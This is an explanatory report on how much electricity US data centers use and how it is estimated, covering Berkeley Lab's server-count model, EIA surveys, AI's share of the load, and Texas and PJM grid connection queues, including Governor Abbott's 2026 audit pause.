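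## How much electricity do US data centers use, and how is it known?

US data centers probably used about 234 billion kWh of electricity in 2025, or 5.6% of the national total, and will probably use between 275 billion and 300 billion in 2026. Nobody has measured either amount. Researchers estimate data center use mainly from the number of servers sold, and they sometimes revise their figures for past years.

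### Why there is no official figure

The EIA acknowledges that no source comprehensively measures data centers' energy use, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The agency runs ten surveys on electric power, but they go to the companies that produce, transmit, deliver and sell electricity rather than to customers, according to a 2025 EIA notice.

Utilities know how much electricity each data center buys because they bill it, but they give the EIA only a total for each sector. Collecting the figures from each utility would be difficult because their contracts with data centers are often confidential, according to *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren.

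In its long-range *Annual Energy Outlook*, the EIA does estimate the electricity used by servers and their cooling, as OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* (2026) describes. That estimate also comes from a model.

The figure usually quoted in federal documents comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a research center funded by the Department of Energy. Its December 2024 report put data centers' electricity use at 176 billion kWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the US total. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, a briefing for members of Congress, still used that figure in May 2026. Berkeley Lab published an update in June.

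### Counting servers

The update, by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, starts with the number of servers shipped to US buyers. It estimates how many are running, how much power each draws on average, and how much more electricity the building needs for cooling and power equipment. In simplified form, the calculation is:

Servers running = last year's total + this year's shipments − shipments that have reached the end of their life

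Average power = (utilization × power when working) + ((1 − utilization) × power when idle)

Annual electricity use = servers running × average power × 8,760 hours × PUE

Utilization is a server's average computing work as a share of its maximum. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a building's total electricity use to the electricity its computing equipment uses. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers had an average PUE of 1.45 in 2024, which means that cooling and other overhead used 0.45 kWh for every 1 kWh used by computing equipment. Buildings that house AI equipment have more efficient cooling, and their average PUE was 1.145.

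Suppose companies install 20,000 AI servers a year and each lasts five years. Once the first ones start to retire, 100,000 will be running. Suppose also that each has a rated power, or maximum draw, of 10 kilowatts (kW) and draws 7.5 kW when working. These numbers are illustrative, but the percentages and the PUE in the table come from the Berkeley Lab update. Training is building an AI model, and inference is using the finished model to answer requests.

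| | Training | Inference | Inference, higher assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power when working | 7.5 kW | 7.5 kW | 7.5 kW |
| Power when idle | 2 kW (20% of rated) | 2 kW (20%) | 3 kW (30%) |
| Utilization | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Average power per server | 6.4 kW | 3.1 kW | 4.35 kW |
| 100,000 servers for a year | 5.6 billion kWh | 2.7 billion kWh | 3.8 billion kWh |
| With cooling and other overhead (× 1.145) | 6.4 billion kWh | 3.1 billion kWh | 4.4 billion kWh |

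The same servers use twice as much electricity for training as for inference. Under the assumptions in the last column, which the researchers consider plausible, the inference figure is 40% higher for the same number of servers.

Researchers have little data for choosing between the two inference columns. The December 2024 report assumed that inference servers ran at 40% utilization. Industry experts then told Berkeley Lab that this was too high, because companies install enough servers for the busiest hours and leave many idle the rest of the time. The update assumes that utilization rises gradually to 20% by 2030.

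Experts also disagree about how much power idle servers use. Measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory support a figure of 20% of rated power, and a hardware architect at a large chipmaker agreed. Other experts suggested that it could reach 50% in commercial data centers, which may keep servers in a more active state so that they respond faster. At 50%, the inference servers in the example would average 5.5 kW instead of 3.1 kW.

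The number of servers is uncertain too. Berkeley Lab buys its shipment data from the market research company IDC, whose analysts estimate sales revenue and divide it by average prices. Custom AI chips, which companies such as Google and Amazon design for their own data centers, are especially hard to count. They made up 27% of the roughly seven million AI chips shipped in 2024. Smith and colleagues have no data on where companies install these chips, so they assume that all of them go to the United States, although Google also rents out its chips in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan.

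The model also counts servers as running from the year they ship, whether or not the grid can supply them, so the estimate will be too high if new servers are waiting for a power connection. Cutting the assumed lifetime from five years to four would remove a fifth of the servers in the example, but it would reduce estimated electricity use in 2030 by only 9% in the real market, because each year's shipments are much larger than the last.

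Smith and colleagues use these methods to estimate that US data centers used 192 billion kWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. They put growth at 14% in 2024, 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, which implies about 168 billion kWh in 2023, 234 billion in 2025 and 302 billion in 2026. The 2023 figure is 8 billion kWh lower than in the December 2024 report, mainly because IDC reduced its count of AI chips and Berkeley Lab changed its assumptions about inference. The shipment data run only through the third quarter of 2025, so part of the 2025 estimate and all of the 2026 estimate are forecasts.

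### Adding up facilities

Researchers can also list data centers and estimate how much electricity each one uses. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues did this for the largest kind, run by companies such as cloud providers, in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). They identified 403 sites that operated between May 2024 and April 2025 and checked them against satellite images.

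The average site could draw up to 39.9 megawatts, so all 403 sites together could draw about 16.1 gigawatts. If they ran at that level all year, they would use 141 billion kWh. Data centers rarely run at full capacity, and Guidi and colleagues assume an average of 58%, which gives 82 billion kWh. An average of 48% would give 68 billion kWh, and 70% would give 99 billion.

The list is incomplete. It covers between 56% and 82% of the electricity used by all large US sites, based on a total of about 120 billion kWh that the researchers derived from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization. The method is more useful for showing where data centers are. Virginia had 142 of the sites and about a quarter of the electricity use, while Texas had only 22 sites.

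The 58% figure also shows why announced gigawatts should not be converted directly into annual electricity use. At 58% of capacity, the 1 GW data center in the earlier example would use 5.1 billion kWh a year instead of 7.0 billion. According to Smith and colleagues, data centers use on average around 50% of the grid capacity they request, because operators ask for a margin and install duplicate equipment in case something fails.

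### Comparing the estimates with electricity sales

The EIA's sales figures can be used to check the Berkeley Lab estimates without relying on server counts. Sales to commercial customers grew by 2.9% in 2025, or about 42 billion kWh, and the Berkeley Lab estimates imply that data center use also grew by 42 billion kWh. Such a close match is partly luck, because the two figures would be expected to agree only if all other commercial customers together used the same amount as in 2024 and utilities classed almost every data center as commercial. But the figures come from unrelated data, so the match makes the 2025 estimate more credible.

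The figures for 2026 don't match as well. Berkeley Lab's growth rate implies an increase of 68 billion kWh in data center use, but in October the EIA expected sales to the whole commercial sector to rise by only 56 billion. Commercial sales rose by 23.7 billion in the first half of the year, compared with about 34 billion if Berkeley Lab's increase were spread evenly over the year.

Data centers could have grown that fast if other commercial customers cut back, or if much of the new demand came from sites that utilities class as industrial or that generate their own power. Some servers in the forecast may also be abroad or not yet running. The growth in commercial sales would allow data centers to add roughly 40 to 56 billion kWh in 2026, for a total of 274 to 290 billion kWh, or 6.4% to 6.8% of US consumption. Berkeley Lab's estimate of 302 billion kWh would be 7.0%.

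Better grid data may be coming. In July 2026 PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, proposed a registry of large electricity users, whose supply it could cut during shortages, according to Aton (2026), in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the interstate power grid, has since approved a requirement for utilities, including those in PJM, to register customers that use 50 megawatts or more, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. The 50-megawatt threshold could still exclude many data centers. More than half of the large sites that Guidi and colleagues listed have a capacity below it, though neighboring buildings might count as one customer.

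### How the estimates compare

Other organizations' estimates for the years up to 2024 are close to Berkeley Lab's. According to Smith and colleagues, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), Goldman Sachs and Boston Consulting Group all estimate that US data center use rose from 60–80 billion kWh around 2017 to 150–200 billion by 2023.

The IEA's estimate of US data center electricity use in 2024 is between 185 billion and 200 billion kWh. Guidi and colleagues quote the higher figure. The lower one is derived from an IEA projection, quoted in *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026), that use will grow by 240 billion kWh, or 130%, by 2030. For 2025, *AI for AI* (2026), a paper from Princeton University, cites more than 200 billion kWh, or 4.8% of US demand. The highest recent figure is the IEA's 7%, reported in The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total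 National Power Demand*.

| Source | Period | Billion kWh | Share of US use | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab, December 2024 | 2023 | 176 | 4.4% | Server count |
| Smith and colleagues | 2023 | about 168 | 4.2% | Server count |
| Smith and colleagues | 2024 | 192 | 4.7% | Server count |
| IEA | 2024 | 185–200 | 4.5–4.9% | Similar to Berkeley Lab's |
| Guidi and colleagues | May 2024–April 2025 | 68–99 | 1.5–2.2% | List of 403 large sites |
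| *AI for AI* | 2025 | over 200 | 4.8% | Cites earlier work |
| Smith and colleagues | 2025 | about 234 | 5.6% | Server count, partly forecast |
| IEA, in The Deep Dive | 2025 | about 294 | 7% | Not comparable with its 2024 figure |
| Smith and colleagues | 2026 | about 302 | 7.0% | Server count, forecast |

The agreement between the IEA and Berkeley Lab for 2024 is weaker evidence than it looks, because they use much the same method. If both overestimate how long servers last, for example, both totals will be too high.

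The IEA's figure of 7% for 2025 is hard to reconcile with its estimate for 2024. Seven percent of US consumption is about 294 billion kWh, around 50% more than the 2024 estimate. The Deep Dive also reports that data center demand grew by 17% in 2025, though that figure may be worldwide. Growth of 17% from the 2024 estimate would give 216 to 234 billion kWh, or 5.2% to 5.6% of US use. The agency may have raised its estimates for earlier years or counted more kinds of facilities.

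The IEA also attributes about half of US demand growth in 2025 to data centers, which is consistent with the lower total. Judging by the growth rates for each sector, retail sales grew by about 82 billion kWh that year. Half of that is 41 billion kWh, almost the same as Berkeley Lab's increase.

### How much of it is AI?

AI probably accounted for between a tenth and a fifth of US data center electricity in 2024, and its share has grown since. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* points out that most statistics don't measure AI's electricity use separately. One building can run AI models alongside email, video and company databases.

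Researchers usually estimate AI's electricity use from that of accelerated servers, which contain graphics processors or other chips suited to AI. The IEA estimates that these servers used about 24% of the electricity consumed by servers worldwide, and 15% of all data center electricity. EPRI put AI's share at 10% to 20% in 2024, according to *Computing at Sea* (2026).

Berkeley Lab's figures provide a rough check for the United States. The country had 30.9 million servers running in 2024, including 4.2 million accelerated servers. The accelerated servers with custom AI chips drew an average of 0.95 kW. If all accelerated servers averaged 1 kW, they would have used about 37 billion kWh, or 42 billion with cooling and other overhead. That is 22% of the 192 billion kWh total, slightly above EPRI's range. By any of these estimates, AI used no more than about 1% of US electricity in 2024.

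Most of the growth since then has come from AI. Smith and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the number of accelerated servers and their rising power draw. If AI accounted for all the growth in their estimates after 2024, it would use 43% to 50% of data center electricity in 2026. That is probably an upper limit, since other computing is growing too.

Counting accelerated servers gives only a rough estimate of AI's electricity use, because accelerators also do scientific and graphics work, and AI services depend on ordinary servers to store data and handle requests. Most of AI's electricity goes to running models for users. Berkeley Lab assumes that training took about 35% of the power that AI servers drew in 2024 and that training's share is falling.

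### Cryptocurrency mining

Cryptocurrency miners earn digital currency by running buildings full of specialized computers that repeat one kind of calculation. Neither the Berkeley Lab figures nor those from Guidi and colleagues include miners' electricity use. The EIA's sales data include it, but not as a separate category, so any growth in mining makes data centers' contribution to sales look larger than it is.

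The EIA estimated in early 2024 that cryptocurrency mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity, or roughly 25 to 90 billion kWh a year. The upper figure is nearly half of Berkeley Lab's estimate of what all other data centers used in 2024. The EIA's 2024 forecast for large flexible loads in Texas does not narrow the range because it combined miners with other data centers.

The agency launched a survey of mining companies that year under emergency authority to get better figures. Two companies sued, claiming the survey was rushed and invasive, and the EIA halted it, as Kearney reported for Reuters in March 2026.

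### Electricity that data centers generate themselves

The EIA may count electricity from a data center's own gas turbines as direct use instead of retail sales. Berkeley Lab's method includes this electricity automatically, because a server uses the same amount wherever the power comes from.

The EIA counts electricity only if the power plant that generates it reports to the agency. The agency's surveys have traditionally covered grid-connected plants of at least one megawatt. If a data center has no grid connection, its electricity could be missing from both the generation and consumption totals.

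So far, the direct-use figures show little sign of large data centers with their own plants. The EIA expected all direct use to rise by 4 billion kWh from 2025 to 2027, but one 1 GW data center that generated all its own power could use 5 to 7 billion kWh a year. Either the EIA expects very few such sites to be running by then, or its forecast leaves them out. If it leaves them out, the record totals for 2026 and 2027 are slightly too low.

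Data centers' backup generators are a smaller gap because they normally run only for tests and emergencies, so they add little to annual electricity use. They matter more to grid operators, who might ask data centers to switch to them during shortages. The EIA has started to compile an inventory of these generators from the air pollution permits that states issue. It began under emergency authority and proposed in March 2026 to continue, according to a comment letter from State Attorneys General (2026). The permits can show each generator's location and size, but usually not how much electricity it produces.

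### The EIA's new surveys

After the cryptocurrency survey failed, the EIA tried a slower approach. On 25 March 2026, it announced three voluntary pilot surveys covering 196 companies that operate data centers in Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. The EIA used online forms in Texas and Washington state and in-person interviews around the capital. The questions covered electricity use, energy sources, servers and cooling.

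The pilots could not produce a total even for those areas, because the agency asked each company about at least one data center, and a large company may operate dozens. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the head of the EIA, Tristan Abbey, said that the results would not be official statistics and that the agency would use them to improve its questions. He planned a second round in at least three more states and expected to complete both rounds by 30 September.

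Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley had asked for a mandatory annual survey. Abbey replied that the EIA "currently" planned to develop one after the pilots. Warren's office described this as securing mandatory reporting, but the agency still had to write the survey, invite public comment and obtain approval. At that stage, it had not published a national timeline or a way to enforce compliance, according to TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* (2026).

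On 27 November 2026, the EIA formally proposed an annual Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, Form EIA-872, for every US data center whose computing equipment is designed to draw at least one megawatt. It expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking about nine hours to prepare, and will accept comments until 26 January 2027. 商傳媒 reports that the definition of a data center includes separate sections of larger buildings and campuses whose buildings share power and cooling.

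The one-megawatt threshold would leave out small server rooms in offices, which Berkeley Lab's model includes, so the survey's total could be somewhat lower than the laboratory's for that reason alone. The difference may be small, because companies' internal data centers, which include many of these rooms, used only about 10% of server electricity in 2023. Guidi and colleagues report that figure and put the 2014 share at more than 60%.

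The proposal does not say whether companies would have to respond, according to Voltgrid News, which also found no published results from the pilots. If the survey were voluntary and Amazon, Google or Microsoft declined to respond, the EIA would have to estimate the electricity use of many of the country's biggest data centers, much as researchers do now.

On 1 December, Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers* (Vincent, 2026) describes the act's data center provisions. According to 商傳媒, the act requires the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its annual survey of utilities. Utilities would then have to identify electricity sold to data centers, regardless of whether they class those customers as commercial or industrial.

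Together, the two forms could also show how much power data centers generate for themselves. The pilots included questions about on-site generation, and if the final survey does too, the EIA could compare data centers' total use with what utilities sold them. The agency plans to run the new survey in 2027, and its first official count would cover 2026.

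## Why does the forecast depend so heavily on Texas and the mid-Atlantic?

The West South Central division, which is Texas and three neighboring states, accounts for about 18% of US electricity sales. In September the EIA expected it to account for 38% of the growth in those sales in 2027. Demand on PJM's mid-Atlantic grid is growing more slowly, but the grid is so large that even a small percentage change there affects the national total. In both places, the forecast depends on which proposed data centers open and when. Texas has spent the second half of 2026 checking which of its proposals are real.

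### The two regions' share of the growth

The EIA's September forecast shows electricity sales in the West South Central division rising from 761 billion kWh in 2026 to 790 billion in 2027, an increase of 29 billion kWh, or 3.8%. Sales in the rest of the country, which buys more than four times as much electricity, rise by only 47 billion kWh, or 1.4%. In the August forecast, before the EIA cut its Texas figures, the division accounted for 53% of national growth in 2027, a higher share than in September.

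PJM's share is harder to calculate because its grid does not match the census divisions, but load figures give a rough idea. In August the EIA expected PJM's load to be 902 billion kWh in 2026, so each 1% of growth adds about 9 billion kWh. That is an eighth of the increase the EIA then expected in national consumption.

In July 2025 the EIA expected demand in PJM to grow by 4% in 2026. At that rate PJM would add about 35 billion kWh in a year, more than West South Central would add in 2027 under the September forecast. The PJM figure relies on an older growth rate and measures load rather than sales, so the comparison shows only that the two regions contribute to growth on a similar scale.

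### Why data centers gather there

Northern Virginia has the highest concentration of data centers in the world, according to an analysis for the state government that the EIA cites. The cluster began when internet companies laid fiber-optic cable there in the 1990s. Cloud companies then came to use the cable, and their customers and competitors followed. Data takes less time to travel between neighboring buildings, so a new data center is often more useful near existing ones.

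Texas has plenty of land, its own natural gas and more wind power than any other state. Because ERCOT's grid lies entirely within Texas, the state sets most of the rules for connecting to it. State leaders also courted the industry. In 2025 Governor Greg Abbott called Texas the "epicenter" of AI development (Webb, 2026, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*).

The Texas Tribune has identified 335 data centers operating in Texas and at least 248 more on the way (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). That makes Texas the second-largest data center market, after Virginia.

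### How a data center gets connected

A developer first asks the local utility for a specific amount of power at a given site and date. Engineers then study whether the existing lines and substations can carry the extra load. In Texas the developer must also supply a dynamic model, which is technical data on how the site will behave on the grid. By August, ERCOT (2026) had reviewed 290 of these models and found only about 18% acceptable at first review.

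Once the study shows what the grid needs, the developer signs an agreement and puts up money for the new equipment. Construction can then take years, partly because some equipment takes 18 months or more to arrive. Before a large site can start drawing power, ERCOT has to include it in a quarterly study of whether the grid would stay stable, and then give final approval.

A data center's electricity use rises gradually as the company installs servers. In August, 17 large data centers and cryptocurrency mines in Texas had completed every step except the final approval. They had requested a combined peak demand of 6,608 megawatts (MW), phased in over five years. Smith and colleagues report that data centers use, on average, half of what they request. At that rate, the 17 sites would eventually use about 29 billion kWh a year, but only about 6 billion kWh in the first year if their demand grew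 in five equal annual steps.

ERCOT used to study large projects one at a time, using a system designed for 40 to 50. It received 225 new requests in 2025, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*. By the time engineers finished one study, other projects nearby had joined the queue and made the results out of date.

ERCOT responded by studying projects in groups. It is the first US grid operator of its kind to do this for large customers, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. Batch Zero, the first of these group studies, is transitional and will happen only once. It covers large loads, which ERCOT defines as sites of 75 MW or more.

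ERCOT sorts these projects into three classes. The most advanced can qualify as base load, which the study takes as given. Less advanced projects become studied load, also called allocated load, and ERCOT will tell each one how much power the grid can supply it in each year from 2028 to 2032. The rest do not qualify and have to wait. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to Texas legislators, explains that the results will also show developers what they must pay and which transmission lines the grid needs.

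### Why a request is not demand

By early August, ERCOT was tracking more than 474 GW of requests, about 90% of them from data centers. That is over five times the grid's record peak of 85.5 GW, set in August 2023. If every project ran at its requested level all year, they would use about 4,150 billion kWh, nearly as much as the United States used in 2025.

The total has also grown faster than anyone could build. It was 438 GW in June, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026). The 36 GW increase in less than two months equals about 40% of the 2023 peak.

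Asking for power is much cheaper than building a data center, so a developer may request connections at several sites and build at whichever gets power first. Other developers secure a site and a place in the queue, hoping to sell both to a technology company. Developers in Batch Zero must now disclose any substantially similar requests they have made, which should make duplicates easier to find.

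ERCOT's own breakdown shows how few requests are well advanced:

| Large-load requests, 28 July 2026 | Projects | GW |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for Batch Zero as base load | 150 | 65 |
| Eligible, class not yet decided | 49 | 25 |
| Eligible as allocated load | 127 | 114 |
| Excluded: no dynamic model | 47 | 20 |
| Excluded: no qualifying study | 315 | 274 |
| **Total** | **688** | **498** |

More than half of the requested power is for projects that have no study qualifying them for Batch Zero. Some of these may be serious proposals that started late. But only 13% of the total was clearly eligible as base load, and the audit had not yet checked those projects either. The table lists far fewer projects than the 1,800 that Cobler reports, perhaps because that count includes smaller sites or separate phases of one site.

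Power companies share these doubts. James Burke, chief executive of Vistra, which owns power plants in Texas and PJM, said queues "were overstated across the country and especially in ERCOT", and blamed speculation by developers. Howland (2026), in *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*, reported his comments on 24 November. Vistra profits when demand for power grows, so Burke has little obvious reason to understate that growth.

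### From requests to load forecasts

To forecast demand from a queue of connection requests, a grid operator has to judge which projects will open, when, and how much of their requested power they will use. Suppose a company wants one 1 GW data center and asks three utilities for a connection. The requests total 3 GW, or 26 billion kWh a year, but only one site gets built. If that site uses half of the power it requested, its average demand will be 0.5 GW once it is full. If it takes five years to fill with servers, it may use only 0.1 GW in the first year, or 0.9 billion kWh, which is one-thirtieth of the total requested.

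These judgments greatly affect ERCOT's forecasts. Vegas said at a June meeting that large projects accounted for more than 250 GW of forecast demand, ABC13 reports, but ERCOT's long-term forecast has peak demand from all customers reaching 154 GW in 2035 (DiGangi, 2026, *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs*). The lower forecast must therefore leave out or heavily discount most of the large projects.

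Even 154 GW would be 80% above the 2023 peak. Webb reports that ERCOT officials think about 65 GW of the projects eligible for Batch Zero are the most likely to be built by 2032. If those sites drew half of their requested power at peak demand, they would add about 33 GW, less than half of the increase ERCOT forecasts by 2035. The rest would have to come from less advanced projects, heavier use at those sites, or other customers.

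Signed contracts are better evidence of future demand than requests, but they can also total a large amount. Data Center Frontier reports that one utility, AEP Texas, says it has 41 GW of contracted load that complies with a 2025 state law on large customers. That is nearly half of ERCOT's 2023 peak demand.

ERCOT plans to use the Batch Zero classes in its next long-term forecast. It has postponed that forecast until it knows which projects qualify as base load, because it expects verified projects to make the forecast more accurate. The postponement also delays its reliability assessment and could delay a December report on whether Texas has enough power plants.

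In PJM, data center developers apply to local utilities, which tell the grid operator about the large projects they expect. PJM reviews these projects and adjusts the output of its load model. A developer could ask utilities in Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania to supply the same data center, and each utility would see only its own request. PJM has to catch the duplicates, and mistakes are expensive because the load forecast determines how much generating capacity PJM buys at auction.

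The EIA's forecast has the same problems because it uses both operators' projections. In 2025 the EIA warned that the opening dates of the proposed data centers and factories were uncertain. Those dates matter more to a forecast that ends in 2027 than whether a project eventually gets built. Delaying a data center's opening from January 2027 to January 2028 may make little difference to a ten-year forecast, but it would remove the center's entire first year of electricity use from the EIA's 2027 figure.

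### Record demand in summer 2026

Demand on ERCOT's grid broke records in the summer of 2026. In each of the six weeks from late July, average demand exceeded a record set in 2023, according to EIA figures that DiGangi reports. In the week of 22 August, demand averaged 74.5 GW, day and night. That is 87% of the old record for a single hour, which the grid also broke that summer.

Heat probably explains why peak demand set a new record in 2026, although the load figures do not separate its effect from that of large customers. Data centers and cryptocurrency mines were already connecting to the grid in 2024 and 2025, but demand did not exceed the August 2023 record until the record heat of 2026.

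Large customers make a record easier to break because they raise demand at all hours. The EIA's 2024 forecast for large flexible loads in Texas works out to an average of 6.2 GW in 2025. If they used about that much in August 2026, they accounted for roughly 8% of the record weekly average. That share is a rough estimate because it relies on an old forecast for a different year.

Their share of demand in the peak hour was probably smaller, because many cryptocurrency miners shut down when power is scarce or expensive. New data centers cannot have added much in late August either, because at the beginning of the month Texas had stopped letting large ones start up.

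### The Texas pause

Abbott had begun to take a harder line on data centers in June. He ordered ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's utilities, to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026). That month, some data centers failed to complete a commission survey about their water and power use.

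On 3 August Abbott told the commission and ERCOT to audit every data center in the connection process before letting any more proceed. He also told them to deny a connection to any project that did not comply with their requirements, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Cobler reports that he gave the incomplete survey as a reason.

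Abbott was running for reelection, and polls showed that Texans opposed data centers in their communities. One poll had him one percentage point ahead of his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, according to Webb. The previous Friday, two other leading Republicans had urged the commission to reject $33 billion of high-voltage power lines that could supply data centers as well as oil and gas producers.

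ERCOT had planned to tell developers on 7 August whether their projects qualified for Batch Zero. It canceled that announcement on the day of Abbott's order, in its *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026). It also stopped giving large data centers and cryptocurrency mines approval to start drawing power. A week later, it asked the commission for permission to give projects a provisional classification by 31 August and a final one after the audit.

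ERCOT did not yet know how long the delay would be, so it did not ask to move the 9 April 2027 deadline for the study's results. *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT*, a guide for developers by the law firm Gibson Dunn, therefore describes the study as paused but its final deadline as unchanged "(yet)".

The audit has two parts. In the first, ERCOT checks whether projects meet the Batch Zero rules. Depending on the type of project, developers may have to prove that they control the land, have ordered equipment, have signed building contracts and have a customer for the finished data center. ERCOT can also visit sites due to start before April 2027. Developers can explain any inconsistencies, but ERCOT will disqualify projects that fail the check or whose developers do not respond.

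According to Cobler's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (2026), ERCOT had planned some of these checks before Abbott changed the timetable and added requirements.

The second part, a community impact review, collects the information Abbott wanted on tax breaks, water, cooling, power supply, ownership and effects on neighbors. It includes smaller sites, so ERCOT is surveying more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*).

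### Which projects the pause covers

The pause is much narrower than Abbott's announcement suggested:

| Type of customer | Effect of the pause |
|---|---|
| Data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more, not yet running | Cannot start until ERCOT finishes checking eligibility |
| Data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 25 to 75 MW, not yet running | Can still connect, but ERCOT wants information for the community review |
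| Factories and other large customers | ERCOT can still approve them |
| Data centers already running | Not affected |

Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections* confirms the last of these exemptions. The exemption for medium-sized sites matters more. In April ERCOT counted 157 medium-sized data centers and cryptocurrency mines waiting to connect, with a combined demand of 8,766 MW, compared with the 6,608 MW of large projects that the pause was expected to hold up by the end of 2026.

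Six more large projects, totaling about 1,959 MW, expected to start in the first quarter of 2027, and up to 17 others, totaling about 6,874 MW, expected to start in the second. ERCOT asked to include them in its stability studies before it finished classifying them, so that the audit alone would not make them miss their start dates.

If the audit finishes on time, it should therefore have little direct effect on electricity use. Delaying the 17 held projects from early August to mid-December would reduce their use by about 2 billion kWh, assuming they grow in five equal steps and use half what they requested. The EIA cut its 2027 sales forecast for the division by 39 billion kWh in September, so it probably expected much longer delays or also doubted other projects.

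### How developers and critics responded

Many in the industry cooperated because developers wanted places in Batch Zero and had little to gain from fighting the governor. Patel (2026) reports in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* that, a week after the order, a growing group including the data center company Skybox and the bitcoin miner Mara had committed to Abbott's standards, and power companies had endorsed the batch process.

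Warner and Thornton (2026), in *Data Center Industry Responds in Wake of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes*, describe a "dramatic" shift in state policy. The law firm Troutman advised companies with deadlines tied to a grid connection to check which contract terms would apply if the rules changed or a project ran late.

Critics thought the pause did too little. Adrian Shelley of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called it "another Band-Aid" and said Abbott had welcomed companies first and left protecting Texans for later. Hinojosa wanted to stop new data centers until the state legislature met, and said Abbott's pause could end after a single day. It has lasted much longer, but its exemptions support the critics' point that many projects could continue. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimates that about 300 large data centers could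 face delays and notes that many others are not covered.

The timing also made people suspicious. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that no large data center would come online in Texas until after the November elections. The Texas Tribune quotes one observer who expected announcements like Abbott's to look different after the election.

Opposition has also spread to the mid-Atlantic. In September, the board of Loudoun County, at the center of Northern Virginia's data center cluster, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline published alongside DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. A pause on applications mostly affects data centers that would open after 2027, so it matters less to the EIA's current forecast than a pause on finished projects in Texas.

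### Where the audit stood in early December

*Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026) reports that the state's environmental regulators had resumed reviewing data center permits by 18 November, when Abbott was the outgoing governor. Environmental permits are separate from grid connections, so this did not allow the held projects to start drawing power.

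ERCOT's reports on both parts of the audit are due on 10 December, and the commission is scheduled to meet on 17 December. The commission must also deal with developers who missed some of the Batch Zero requirements. ERCOT received 41 requests for exceptions in July and planned to consider 11 of them, mostly about late financial security. It did not plan to advance at least 27 others, including 21 from developers without a qualifying study.

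The pause could also slow the grid studies. Walton (2026) reported in August, in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, that officials expected it might affect the long-term load forecast and the reliability assessment. The state legislature meets in January 2027, and Troutman expects the commission to ask for more power over data centers. Projects that pass the audit could therefore face new rules before they open.

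The EIA's next outlook comes out on 8 December, two days before ERCOT's reports are due. Unless ERCOT files early, the EIA won't be able to use the audit's results until its January outlook.

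## How has the forecast changed, and how accurate were earlier ones?

During 2026, the EIA's forecasts of total electricity use in 2026 and 2027 changed by about 1%, but the growth it expected in 2027 fell by half. Its recent forecasts for the current or following year have been within about 1% of the latest figures. The EIA now expects growth of 2.1% in 2026 and 1.5% in 2027, so a record in 2026 is almost certain and another in 2027 is likely.

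### The forecasts by issue

Growth in 2026 is measured from the figure for 2025, which the EIA has changed twice. It put 2025 consumption at 4,198 billion kWh in January, 4,195 billion from February to October, and 4,216 billion in November. The November totals come from *AI數據中心需求飆升 美國電力消費估2027年再創新高* (吳, 2026), which gives them at one-tenth of their correct size, but its sales figures for each sector confirm the correct scale.

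| 2026 issue | Total for 2026, billion kWh | Growth in 2026 | Total for 2027, billion kWh | Growth in 2027 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,256 | 58 | 4,364 | 108 | DiSavino |
| February | 4,268 | 73 | 4,372 | 104 | DiSavino |
| March | 4,260 | 65 | 4,388 | 128 | EIA |
| April | 4,244 | 49 | 4,381 | 137 | DiSavino |
| May | 4,248 | 53 | 4,379 | 131 | DiSavino |
| June | 4,271 | 76 | 4,397 | 126 | DiSavino |
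| July | 4,269 | 74 | 4,399 | 130 | DiSavino |
| August | 4,268 | 73 | 4,391 | 123 | EIA |
| September | 4,270 | 75 | 4,349 | 79 | News reports |
| October | 4,288 | 93 | 4,356 | 68 | Folha de S.Paulo |
| November | 4,306 | 90 | 4,370 | 64 | 吳 |

The EIA forecast a record for both years in every issue, and Reuters used almost the same headline from January to July, but the expected growth changed substantially. Between July and October, the EIA cut its forecast of growth in 2027 from 130 billion kWh (3.0%) to 68 billion kWh (1.6%). It lowered its forecast of electricity use in 2027 by 43 billion kWh and raised its forecast for 2026 by 19 billion kWh, which together account for the 62 billion kWh reduction in growth.

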